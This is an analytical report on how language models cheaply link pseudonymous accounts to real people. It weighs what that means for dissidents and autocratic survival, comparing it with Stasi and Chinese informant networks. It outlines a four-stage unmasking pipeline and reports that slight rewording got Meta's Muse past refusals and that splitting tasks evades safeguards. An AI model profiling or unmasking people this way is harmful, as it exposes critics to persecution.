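# Cheap AI unmasking of pseudonymous speech and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule

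## What pseudonymity protects, and what is being asked

Pseudonymity means speaking or writing under a lasting name that does not openly identify the person using it. People living under authoritarian governments have long used it to criticise their rulers, and the internet made it easy and common. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work of unmasking, or linking a pseudonymous account to its real owner. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a search costing $1 to $4 per profile named 67% of a group of forum users, and nine in ten of its answers were right, though these profiles were easier to identify than most. The political question is how much this weakens dissent, prolongs autocratic rule, and raises the chance that some autocracy becomes permanent.

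Authors can publish under their real names, anonymously, or under a pseudonym. An unsigned leaflet or a post on a message board without accounts is anonymous because nothing connects it to whatever the same author writes next. A pseudonym connects an author's posts to one another without openly connecting them to a person. This lets readers follow a writer for years and decide whether to trust him. But personal details also accumulate across those posts, and Lermen and colleagues warn that each one raises the odds of identification.

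The protection a pseudonym gives also depends on whom it hides the author from. Where the law makes platforms register users by phone number or identity card, the police can look up who owns an account even if its readers know only the pseudonym.

The Chinese blog Program Think illustrates what a pseudonym does for a critic. From 2009 its author mixed computer security advice with attacks on Communist Party rule, until the posts stopped in May 2021. Nectar Gan's 2023 CNN report, *An influential Chinese blogger disappeared from the internet*, recounts that Shanghai police took Ruan Xiaohuan, an information-security engineer, from his home the day after the last post, and that a court sentenced him to seven years for inciting subversion. CNN could not confirm that Ruan was the blogger, and the court papers do not name the blog. The Committee to Protect Journalists, in its profile *Ruan Xiaohuan*,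 and the human rights group Dui Hua, in *Blogger admitted into Tilanqiao Prison after long delays*, both identify him as the author. Ruan lost his appeal in December 2024.

If they are right, the pseudonym kept Ruan from being punished for his writing for twelve years. The authorities knew about the blog by 2016, when the Cyber Security Association of China asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove the author's data on the families of party leaders. But without a name, the police did not know whom to arrest. Ruan's wife, Bei Zhenying, told CNN that even she had known nothing about his political writing.

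The blog's readers also benefited. Xiao Qiang, founder of the censorship-tracking site China Digital Times, said in a radio report on Connecticut Public (2023) that the blog drew hundreds of thousands of people, who saw that its author lived behind the same censorship as they did and still thought independently. People who privately doubt the government cannot learn from state television or careful neighbours how many others share their doubts, but a critical blog with a busy comment section gives them at least a hint. The judges in Ruan's case seem to have cared about this, since they complained in the verdict that many internet users had read, commented on and shared the articles.

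### Practical obscurity

Few critics had Ruan's skill at covering his tracks, but most were safe without it because no one would pay to find them.

Lawyers and archivists call this kind of protection practical obscurity. The Society of American Archivists, in its dictionary entry *practical obscurity*, applies the term to court files that were always open to the public but that only a determined and resourceful person could find. The idea gained legal weight in the United States in 1989. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the criminal record of a man with alleged links to organised crime. An appeals court saw little to protect, because the individual entries were already public somewhere, but the Supreme Court disagreed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the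 justices held that a person can keep a strong privacy interest in facts that are individually public, because compiling them creates something that was hard to obtain before. Salem Press's account of the case says the man's arrests and convictions spanned decades and were scattered across different courthouses, so anyone who wanted the whole record would have had to search for it.

A pseudonymous critic might mention a university in one post, complain about a commuter line in another and reveal a profession in a third. None of these details on its own identifies the critic, but together they may fit only one person. Lermen and colleagues use "practical obscurity" for the assumption that unmasking is possible in theory but too costly to carry out on a large scale. Skilled investigators could do it by hand, but their employers reserved them for valuable targets. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026)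 similarly write in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that re-identifying people used to require specialist knowledge, purpose-built algorithms and manual checking.

A rough estimate shows how the labour needed to unmask accounts protects the people behind them. Suppose an investigator needs five hours per account (Lermen and colleagues say only that the work could take hours). A security service examining 100,000 critical accounts would need 500,000 hours of skilled labour, or about 250 people working for a year. Few services would use that much labour on people who complain about food prices to forty followers. At $1 to $4 per account, using AI to examine the same accounts costs $100,000 to $400,000, not counting any follow-up by human officers.

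State surveillance more widely used to be limited by how much data agencies could analyze. The US National Security Agency, for example, gathered far more than it could read. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after spending billions of dollars on mass data collection, the agency could point Congress to little more than one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

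Lermen and colleagues say explicitly that their system relies on signals a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that what has changed is the cost. Bei used signals of this kind when she looked for an explanation of her husband's sentence. She found Program Think and recognised his writing style, his bluntness, and a lull in posting that matched four months when he had been ill in bed. The evidence on the blog was all public, but she had the great advantage of starting from one man she knew well, where a police force may start from millions of strangers.

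### How regimes end, and what permanence would mean

In this report, an autocracy is a country whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections. Its regime is the group in power and the rules that group uses to pick leaders and make decisions. Regime turnover is the end of a regime by any route, such as a coup, an uprising, a lost war or a negotiated handover. A change of leader within the regime does not count. The Soviet regime, for example, survived Stalin's death in 1953 and lasted until 1991. Turnover also does not have to bring democracy. The Iranian revolution of 1979 replaced one autocracy with another.

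The hazard rate is the chance that a regime still in place ends within the next year. If the rate stays constant at *h*, the regime lasts 1/*h* years on average, and its chance of surviving *n* more years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At a rate of 4%, chosen only for illustration, the regime lasts 25 years on average and has about a 1.7% chance of surviving another 100 years.

Entrenchment means a lower hazard rate, which is the chance that a regime ends in a given year. Suppose a new tool of control raises a regime's expected lifespan from 25 years to 35. Its hazard rate then falls from 4% to just under 2.9%. Ten more years of censorship and political prisoners would seriously harm everyone who lives there, but the regime would still be far from permanent. Its chance of surviving a century would rise to about 5.5%, and its chance of surviving two centuries to about 0.3%.

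Lock-in is entrenchment so complete that the regime could last indefinitely. A regime with a constant hazard rate above zero, however small, is certain to end eventually. A regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if its hazard rate keeps falling, fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite sum over an endless future. For instance, if the rate starts at 4% and shrinks by a twentieth of its value every year, the yearly risks add up to 0.8, and the regime has about a 45% chance of never ending. A one-off drop from 4% to 1% would raise the expected lifetime to a century but give the regime no chance of lasting forever. So evidence that a technology helps autocrats survive is not by itself evidence for lock-in, which needs a further argument about why the risks to the regime would keep shrinking and why no outside shock would bring them back.

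### The causal chain

The worry that cheap unmasking could contribute to permanent autocracy rests on a sequence of steps:

1. Language models make identification cheap, and a security service puts names to many more pseudonymous critics than it could before.
2. People learn of this or suspect it, and some stop posting out of fear. This holding back of lawful or wanted speech is known as a chilling effect.
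3. With fewer critical voices in view, discontented people find it harder to discover one another and to act together, for example by turning up at the same protest.
4. The police can more easily punish those who carry on, because they know whom to visit.
5. A weaker opposition brings down fewer regimes, and the hazard rate falls.
6. In at least one country it falls so far, and keeps falling for so long, that the regime locks in.

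One weak step in the chain limits the total effect, so someone convinced by the first four steps could still conclude that the effect is very small. If most autocracies end in coups that a few officers plan face to face, even complete silence online would barely lower the hazard rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one regime ending in five depends on pseudonymous speech, and that cheap unmasking prevents a tenth of those endings. The hazard rate then falls by a fiftieth, from 4% to 3.92%, and the average regime lasts about six months longer.

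Identifying critics can weaken an opposition through fear or through arrest, and either can work where the other fails. Fear also reduces the opportunity for arrests, because people who have gone quiet give the police little to arrest them for. Fear depends on what people believe the state can do, so a government might silence critics with a tool that works badly, or one that it has only announced. A poor tool would help the police less, because they need the right name.

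### The marginal effect

The risk from AI unmasking should be measured against the ways critics can already be traced. Autocracies already have rules that make users register under their real identities. They can also order a platform to hand over a user's records, put spyware on a suspect's phone, or recruit informants. Commercial data can also identify people. Ball points out that a person who has once used a social media account to log in to a delivery service may have tied that account to a name and a home address, in data that American federal agencies can legally buy.

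The marginal effect of cheap unmasking is the difference it makes compared with an otherwise identical world where states have only these other tools. For regime survival, it is the part of any drop in the hazard rate that would not have happened without cheap unmasking. Ruan's arrest is not part of this effect. Gan does not explain how the police found him, but they came for him in May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and did not have the systems that Lermen and colleagues tested.

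Cheap unmasking must make almost no difference to many accounts. A critic who posts on a domestic platform under a registered phone number can already be identified, and a famous dissident is worth an expensive investigation anyway. The people with most to lose write on foreign platforms that will not answer their government's requests, and have too few readers to justify a week of a detective's time. How much cheap unmasking matters for politics depends a good deal on how many such people there are and whether their small audiences together could threaten a regime.

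What is publicly known about governments' use of language models is consistent with either a small or a large effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes Claude, describes state-linked operators in China, Iran and Mali who used the model in surveillance work that also drew on older assets such as identity registries, case files and intercepted calls. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the news site Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That suggests a small effect, but the same article reports that a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence operation shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month.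 A service that can work at that rate could go beyond its traditional targets, even if it has not done so yet. Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, and it chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to how common the practice is.

Cheap unmasking could even make regimes less secure. People who had only complained may become committed opponents after the police visit them or a friend. Those who assume the state already knows their names have less to lose by marching. Others may leave public forums for small circles of people they trust, where security services learn less about their plans. Mistaken identifications could add to the anger. If nine in ten identifications are correct, police who summon a thousand supposed critics will call in about a hundred people who never wrote the posts in question, some of whom were presumably loyal to the government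 before.

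## How language models link a pseudonym to a person, and how often they are right

To unmask an account, an investigator works out what its posts reveal about their author and then looks for a real person who fits. Lermen and colleagues recount that earlier researchers had shown language models could do the first step, inferring someone's location, occupation and income from forum posts. But one team that went on to look for names had to search LinkedIn by hand. In the February 2026 experiments, the models also did the searching.

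Recall and precision measure how well this works. Recall is the share of accounts that the system matches correctly, counting only accounts whose owner is among the candidates. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right. An operator can raise one by accepting a lower value for the other. For example, a system that answers only when a match is nearly certain makes few mistakes but misses many people.

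### Why earlier methods needed structured data

In the best-known earlier attack, from 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some Netflix customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Netflix had released its customers' film ratings, without their names, for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve its recommendations. The researchers' program compared which films each person had rated, how highly, and when. It gave more weight to matching ratings of obscure films than of blockbusters, because fewer people rate obscure films.

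That comparison works only if both sets of records have the same form, as film ratings do and forum posts don't. If a woman complains in a post that night shifts on the children's ward have ruined her sleep, she reveals her occupation, but a program built to compare ratings can't extract it. Other early attacks relied on maps of who knew whom, or on flaws in a particular website. One group of economists recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of the posts on a job-market rumour forum by exploiting a weakness in how the site generated usernames. Identifying someone from ordinary prose on an ordinary site still required a person to read the posts.

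### The four stages

Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate. They withheld the code to avoid making misuse easier.

In the extract stage, a language model reads an account's posts and writes a short description of the author. It keeps details that are distinctive and likely to stay true, such as a home city or a trade, and leaves out small talk. It does the same for every candidate.

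The search stage turns each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. "Nurse on a children's ward" is close to "paediatric hospital staff" although the phrases share no words. Computers compare embeddings very quickly, so this stage can narrow thousands or even millions of candidates to a short list. It is much worse at ranking the right candidate first. In one Reddit experiment, the right candidate was among the 15 closest matches about 80% of the time, but the closest match was often someone else.

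In the reason stage, a language model reads the short list and picks the best match, or none. It can distinguish two beekeepers from Leeds, for example, because one has a daughter at university and the other is twenty-three. In some experiments, a more capable and expensive model then checked the pick. This adds little to the cost because the expensive model processes only one candidate per account.

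The calibrate stage determines which proposed matches to trust. The system can prompt the model to rate its confidence in each match, or it can have a model compare matches two at a time and rank them. The operator then sets a threshold and discards everything below it. This ranking method needs a large batch of accounts, so it suits a mass search better than the pursuit of one person.

### What the experiments found

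Lermen and colleagues ran seven experiments, and the results vary too much to summarize with one percentage. In the first four, an agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) searched the open web. In the other three, the staged pipeline searched a fixed pool of candidates.

| Experiment | People or accounts tested | Candidate pool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | open web | 67% | 90% |
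| Reddit academics | 25 | open web | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | open web | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | open web | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit film discussions | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 90% |
| Reddit histories cut in two | 5,000 | 10,000 | about 33% | 99% |

The result that made headlines came from a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn page in their profile, which let the researchers check the agent's answers. The researchers removed names, links and usernames, then gave the agent a summary of each account. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. At $1 to $4 per account, each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6.

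The two small Reddit experiments show that identifying people depends heavily on what they write about. Academics who discuss their research interests are fairly easy to find. Many of the career-advice seekers wrote about software engineering in general terms, and without their direct identifiers, little distinguished them from one another.

The scientists were the only people in the study who were truly anonymous to the researchers. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 of them about how they used AI. The agent tried to identify the 33 who talked about their past research. As far as the researchers could judge by hand, it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. It declined to name anyone or found nobody for the other 22. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported the result as 9 of 125, which is the share of the whole collection, while The Decoder's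 *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reported 9 of 33, which is the success rate among the people the agent looked for.

In the LinkedIn experiment, the researchers worked in the opposite direction, starting from a known person and looking for that person's Hacker News account. Police might do the same with the staff list of a university that the government considers troublesome. The pipeline found 45.1% of the accounts at 99% precision, though a separate analysis in the paper gives a recall of 33% for the same pool and precision. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%, even though a language model had first converted the posts into the structured form it requires. Without the reason stage, the pipeline's recall was only 4.4%.

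The film experiment used Reddit users who posted both in the site's largest film forum and in at least one smaller one. The researchers treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts and gave the system only the user's opinions about films. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The overall figure was low because nearly half of the users were in the one-film group and only 241 had ten or more films in common. A casual film fan who never mentioned anything else would therefore be fairly safe, but few people who write about politics for years mention so little of their lives.

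The last experiment simulates someone abandoning an account and opening a new one. The researchers split each user's Reddit history in two, removed a year of comments around the split, and used the pipeline to match the older half to the newer half. It correctly matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

### When few accounts have a match

In all three pipeline experiments, every account in the main test had a match somewhere in the pool. A security service would not be so lucky. Suppose it compares accounts that criticise the government with the public profiles of the country's university graduates. Some critics never went to university and others live abroad, and for those the right answer is no name at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this changes precision:

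Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool. TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of accounts with a match that the system links to the wrong person. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of accounts without a match that the system links to somebody. The top of the fraction counts the right answers and the bottom counts all answers.

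Assume, for illustration, a recall of 45%, a false match rate of 2% and a false positive identification rate of 0.5%. A service that runs 100,000 accounts through this system gets the following:

| Share of accounts with a match | Correct names | Wrong names, owner in the pool | Wrong names, owner not in the pool | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,500 | 200 | 450 | 87% |
| 1% | 450 | 20 | 495 | 47% |
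| 0.1% | 45 | 2 | 500 | 8% |

The system performs equally well in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer accounts it can match to the right person, while the number it can only match to the wrong person stays close to 100,000.

The cost of a correct name also rises. At $1 to $4 per account examined, a correct name would cost roughly $220 to $890 in the 1% row and ten times that in the 0.1% row. Newspapers quote the $1 to $4 price of a single search, but many searches may find nobody.

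Officers can still use a list with many wrong names. In the 1% row, they would investigate 965 names instead of 100,000 accounts, and nearly half of the names would be right. Officers who check each name before acting can tolerate low precision, and so can a government that does not mind frightening innocent people. A government could also match more of the accounts by searching state identity databases, which cover people who have no public profile.

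A stricter threshold also reduces false matches. Lermen and colleagues added about 5,000 Reddit accounts with no match to the 5,000 that had one, and calculated how the pipeline (without the tournament) would perform as matches became rarer. Even with only one account in 10,000 having a match, they estimated recall of about 9% at 90% precision. They conclude that such systems can find the few identifiable people even when almost everyone else is unidentifiable.

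A test with 5,000 accounts is too small to confirm that result. To keep 90% precision at those odds, the system must wrongly name someone for no more than about one unmatched account in a million. Even if it made no such mistake in the test, the true rate could, by the usual statistical rule, be as high as six in 10,000, and precision would then be about 1.5%. The researchers acknowledge that estimates become very noisy when matches are rare. It is safer to conclude that a strict threshold preserves some recall than to rely on the 90% figure.

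### Investigating a named person

A name produced by the pipeline is only a lead that someone has to check, and agents have made checking cheaper too. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a name, plus enough detail to rule out namesakes, and compiles a dossier on the person from sources that anyone can query online.

*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a test that compared the agent with three private investigators, whom the team hired at an average of $72 an hour. Investigators and agent had to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven consenting volunteers. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools. They spent about four hours on each case, at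 an average cost of $284, and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78% when its budget rose to $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer.

Seven people is a small sample, and the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit addresses, as they normally would. So the test shows that agents are much cheaper at online research, the part of an investigation that matters most for tracing an account.

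In the larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers for around $100 each. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words, and 89 volunteers read theirs in full and rated it. They gave it 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. Their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to produce it, which would have cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rate. This estimate is rough because the volunteers are not experts on how long an investigation takes. About 80% of them found at least one fact that they thought was extremely hard to find. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the agent worked out one man's home address, which he was sure had never appeared online, and found another volunteer's long-used anonymous social media account.

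Antipov reports that almost 97% of the volunteers spotted at least one mistake in the dossiers, and that a closer check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of the statements were false. In one case, a family had made a Facebook page for its cat, and the agent took the cat to be the volunteer's sister. It wrongly accused another volunteer of exaggerating his achievements. A false sentence in a long and mostly accurate file is easy to believe, and an officer who reads hundreds of these files will not catch every error.

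*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower prices. Its agent takes a full name and an affiliation and builds a profile within ten minutes for under $3, with more than 90% of the facts correct. Like the dossier agent, it starts with a name, so its accuracy is little evidence of how often a system can find the name behind a pseudonym. Chen and colleagues also sketch how a system could find that name. A student posts a screenshot of a conference's acceptance email with the personal details blacked out and says it is their first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the region the student is posting from. The region has only one university, and the student's name can be found from the conference's public list of accepted papers.

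A security service could use these tools to search for matches and check them cheaply. A $100 dossier on each of the 965 people in the example above would cost $96,500 in total. Nobody has measured how many of the wrong names such a check would remove.

### A consumer product that names account holders

In September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal AI agent called Muse. Reporters from the investigative outlet Hunterbrook spent two days asking it to find members of particular groups, including undocumented immigrants, election workers and Iranian dissidents. Antipov (2026) reports in *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* that Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request. It read posts, comments and old usernames, and sometimes added a full name or an employer from the web. In one test it named a person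 whom news outlets had kept anonymous because of the risk of persecution. In another it linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner.

The reporters' test produced examples but no error rate, so it cannot show how often Muse is right. The test still matters because of the data Muse can reach. Other companies' assistants have no comparable access, since Meta does not offer outsiders a general tool for searching posts on Facebook and Instagram. If a foreign platform's own agent will identify its users for anyone who asks, the platform protects them less by refusing police requests for their records, because an officer with an ordinary account can ask the agent.

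Muse also collects information about people who have never used it. Antipov (2026), in *Ник. Имя. Работа. Друзья. Марк Цукерберг решил деанонимизировать планету*, summarises internal instructions, obtained by the magazine WIRED, for the agent to keep a page on each important person in its user's life. The agent is meant to update these pages about once an hour, using conversations, connected services and public information. The user can delete a page, but the person it describes has no control over it. Meta keeps each user's data in a separate virtual machine, so outsiders should not be able to search these pages, but police who seized a user's phone might still find the ones about the user's friends.

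### How far the results apply to dissidents

The people in the largest open-web experiment had published their names beside their accounts. The researchers removed the names, but people who are willing to be identified probably also mention more employers, cities and projects than people who fear arrest. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for people who are hiding. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrong more often on an ordinary profile. Even if that is true, precision would be lower for careful people, because the system would correctly match fewer of them and the same number of wrong matches would make up a larger share of its answers.

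Matching also requires information about the person under their real name. Hacker News users tend to have detailed professional profiles on LinkedIn, while a bus driver who posts angry comments about the president may have no public text under his own name. Some of the best clues never appear online. Bei Zhenying recognised her husband as the blogger Program Think partly because a gap in the posts coincided with his illness, which no public profile would have recorded.

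The figures for whole countries are projections. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these measurements, on which recall drops by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold, to 45% for a million candidates and 27% for a hundred million. Their projection from the Reddit data gives about 35% for a million, and they warn of large margins of error. No experiment has tested a pool close to a million. However, police seldom need to search an entire population, because details in an account's posts, such as complaints about one city's buses, can rule out most of the country.

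These tests also provide little evidence about languages other than English, because Hacker News and the Reddit forums they use are overwhelmingly in English. Performance may be worse in Burmese or Amharic, since models learn mostly from English text and the public web holds less text in those languages to search. The Muse test included Iranian dissidents but did not measure accuracy for them.

The models may have had an unfair advantage, because their training data probably included some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the models' success. Letting the model reason for longer raised recall in the film experiment from 5.2% to 8.5%, which memory alone would not do, and they suspect that most training data doesn't include LinkedIn profiles. The gain from longer reasoning also suggests that the published figures are somewhat out of date,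 since the experiments used models from late 2025 and newer ones reason better.

My best reading of this evidence would put recall for careful dissidents well below 67%, but nobody has measured how far below.

### What can be done about it

Posting less makes a person harder to identify, as the film experiment shows, but a critic who wants readers has to keep writing. Lermen and colleagues also point out that the details their system uses are what make online communities worthwhile. Changing pseudonyms every few years gives partial protection at best, because the pipeline reconnected many Reddit users after a year's gap. Deleting old posts may also come too late, because the researchers got the Reddit comments they studied from public archives that anyone can download.

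Asking a language model to rewrite posts can disguise a writer's style, but the pipeline relies mainly on what people talk about. Removing names and links is not enough either, since the researchers had already removed them from the accounts they tested. More thorough tools use a language model to blur or remove revealing content. Lermen and colleagues consider these better suited to free text than older anonymisation methods, which were designed for structured databases, but even the newer tools leave some identifying clues. A 2024 study offers some evidence that heavy editing works. Language models could identify many people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Editing this heavily is less practical for bloggers, because a court can cut whole paragraphs from a ruling but a blogger who did the same would have little left to publish.

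False clues gave little protection in the one trial so far. 爱范儿 reports that a volunteer in the dossier study planted misleading details online, including a wrong birth year and thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent identified these as false and noted in the dossier that its target was trying to cover his tracks, though the girlfriend detail made it use an extra 5% of its budget.

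Platforms can limit how much data any one visitor downloads, detect automated copying and stop offering bulk exports. These measures would make it harder to collect millions of candidates. They would do less against an agent that reads one account at a time, as a human visitor does, and nothing against a platform's own assistant.

The companies that supply the models could make them refuse to profile people. Among the volunteers in the dossier study, 42% thought that AI assistants should usually refuse such requests and 14% thought they should usually help. Current refusals are inconsistent. Muse sometimes refused the Hunterbrook reporters' requests, but slightly rewording a request often changed its answer. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT in the spring of 2026 and received substantive guidance for 33 of them.

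AI companies could train their models to refuse more consistently, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would stop a determined user. Their pipeline splits the work into summarising posts, searching for similar texts and ranking the results, so the user never has to ask a model to unmask anyone. Businesses routinely give models such tasks for innocent reasons. A provider would have to recognise the purpose from the pattern of requests, and the user could spread those requests over several accounts or providers.

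A government can also avoid the providers by running an open-source model on its own computers. It then needs no company's permission, and no company can see what it is doing. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a different kind of misuse, romance scams. The leading commercial models' safeguards held up, but medium-sized open-source models did the job for less than a tenth of what human scammers cost. Unmasking may require a more capable model than romance scams do.

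## What informant networks cost and what they achieved

Security services have traditionally learned who their critics are from people close to those critics. East Germany built one of the densest informant networks in history, and researchers gained access to its files after the regime fell. The files show roughly how much a state used to spend on learning about its critics and how much security it gained.

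### How the Stasi recruited and used informants

East Germany founded its Ministry for State Security (Stasi) in February 1950 and expanded it after strikes and demonstrations surprised the leadership in June 1953. The Stasi preferred quiet methods to open persecution and regarded informants as its main weapon, as Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) explain in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*. Its officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned volunteers away. A recruit carried on with his ordinary life, because he was useful only as long as colleagues, friends and neighbours trusted him. He met his officer regularly in secret to report on them.

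Most informants cooperated out of conviction, some for material benefits, and a very small number because of blackmail, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection. Informants typically served for six to ten years or longer, and more than half belonged to the ruling party.

Officers wanted reports on anything from private remarks to organised opposition. They used these reports to decide whom to arrest, but also to keep students out of university or block employees' promotions. Critics' relatives regularly got into trouble too. According to Lichter and colleagues, a favourite method was to spread distorted stories with enough truth in them to destroy someone's reputation.

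### How many people it took

The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff at the end, according to Gieseke in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi Records Archive. Western publications in the 1980s had guessed about 25,000. Erich Honecker, the head of the ruling party, later claimed that his security minister had told him the figure was 35,000, a claim Gieseke finds hard to believe.

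The Stasi's staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. One suggested reason is that the Stasi was switching to more laborious ways of breaking up opposition groups from within, though Gieseke considers the question open. The Stasi largely drew up its own staffing plans, but in 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered an end to the growth because the economy was struggling and fewer young people were reaching working age. The staff kept growing until 1987, but at less than half the earlier rate.

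The number of informants is less certain. In 2008 the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs counted about 189,000 for 1989, or a little over 1% of the population, as DW reported in *Citizen Spies* (2008). An earlier estimate was 174,000. Another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, objected that the new total included people who had only lent the Stasi a flat for secret meetings, and officials who dealt with it as part of their normal work.

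The Stasi Records Agency (BStU) checked samples of both groups in its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). In about half of 502 usable files on secret meeting places, no informant had provided the flat. The agency thought this overstated the error in the total, partly because officers had probably destroyed many files on real informants in 1989. It also examined all 144 surviving files on people in the second group in one county, Nordhausen. Thirteen contained no reports and 51 contained reports only about work, but 43 of the people had also informed on their life outside work.

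The agency kept the total of 189,000 but warned that it counts files, many of which had lain untouched for long periods. Lichter and colleagues use a lower figure of 142,000 for the 1980s, or 0.84% of the population. The usual estimate that about 1% of East Germans were informants is therefore fair for registered informants but too high for those actively reporting.

The officers who met the informants were a small part of the Stasi's staff. Zwie-Gespräch (1994), a German magazine about the Stasi's legacy, put their number at about 12,000 in 1988, when they handled 109,281 informants, not counting the officials in Kowalczuk's second group. Each officer had, on average, about nine informants to meet, instruct and write up. The rest of the staff included telephone tappers, border controllers, bodyguards and foreign intelligence officers.

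### The Soviet Union and China

Lichter and colleagues note, citing Harrison and Zaksauskienė among others, that the Stasi had notably more full-time staff for its size than the other secret services of the Eastern Bloc, including the Soviet KGB. A cost estimate based on East Germany is therefore at the high end of what communist states paid.

China today has a similar share of informants to East Germany's but far fewer secret police per resident. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates in the China Leadership Monitor that the most common type of informant makes up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, most of them unpaid. The police ministry's domestic security branch probably has only about 100,000 agents, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). At East Germany's ratio of secret police to residents, China would have 8.4 million agents.

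China has about one such agent for every 14,000 residents, while the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese figure leaves out the separate Ministry of State Security and the Stasi figure includes many people who did not watch residents. But the gap is too large to be explained by that alone. China also has about two million uniformed police, and Pei says the party's reach into society and the economy makes it easy to recruit informants.

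A state organised like this employs so few secret police that cheaper identification would save little on their salaries. The scarce resource is probably the time to read informants' reports. With 100 to 150 informants for every domestic security agent, someone other than the agents must read most of the reports, or they go unread. Language models could do much of this reading, which would make an existing informant network more productive.

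### The cost of watching one resident

The Stasi's wage bill, which was only part of its budget, was probably between about 1.3 billion and 2.4 billion East German marks a year. The lower figure assumes that all 91,000 staff earned 1,172 marks a month, the average for a worker in state-owned industry. The higher figure assumes that they all earned 2,242.50 marks a month, which Gieseke calculates was the most that a captain who handled informants and had at least ten years' service could earn. The actual bill probably fell between the two because most of the staff earned well above the national average but many held junior posts. The range is equivalent to about 78 to 148 marks a year for each of East Germany's 16.5 million residents.

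These sums are hard to convert into dollars because the East German mark did not trade freely. Suess, in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, reports that in 1988 East German industry had to spend 4.2 marks to earn one West German mark through exports. The Stasi looks cheap at this rate, because the rate reflects how poorly East German goods sold abroad and not what a salary could buy at home. It looks expensive at the official rate of one to one. The table uses both rates, and assumes 1.76 West German marks to the dollar, roughly the 1988 average, and a 2.8-fold rise in American consumer prices since then.

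| Whose pay is counted | East German marks per resident per year | Today's dollars at 4.2 to 1 | Today's dollars at 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12,000 officers who handled informants, at the captain's pay | 20 | $7 | $31 |
| All 91,000 staff, at the average worker's wage | 78 | $29 | $123 |
| All 91,000 staff, at the captain's pay | 148 | $56 | $236 |

These figures leave out buildings, equipment, pensions, subsidised housing and whatever the Stasi paid its informants. It probably paid each informant little, since few served mainly for material reasons. Officers' pay was the larger expense. At the captain's rate, it came to about 2,950 marks a year for each informant handled, or two and a half months of an average worker's wages.

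The Stasi's spending came to $29 or $56 a year per resident, which is more than the $1 to $4 per account that Lermen and colleagues paid, but not enormously more. The Stasi figure is low because it counts the whole population as watched, although the Stasi did not watch everyone equally. If its 91,000 staff had each worked 2,000 hours a year and divided their time evenly, every resident would have received 11 hours of attention a year, far too little to follow someone's life.

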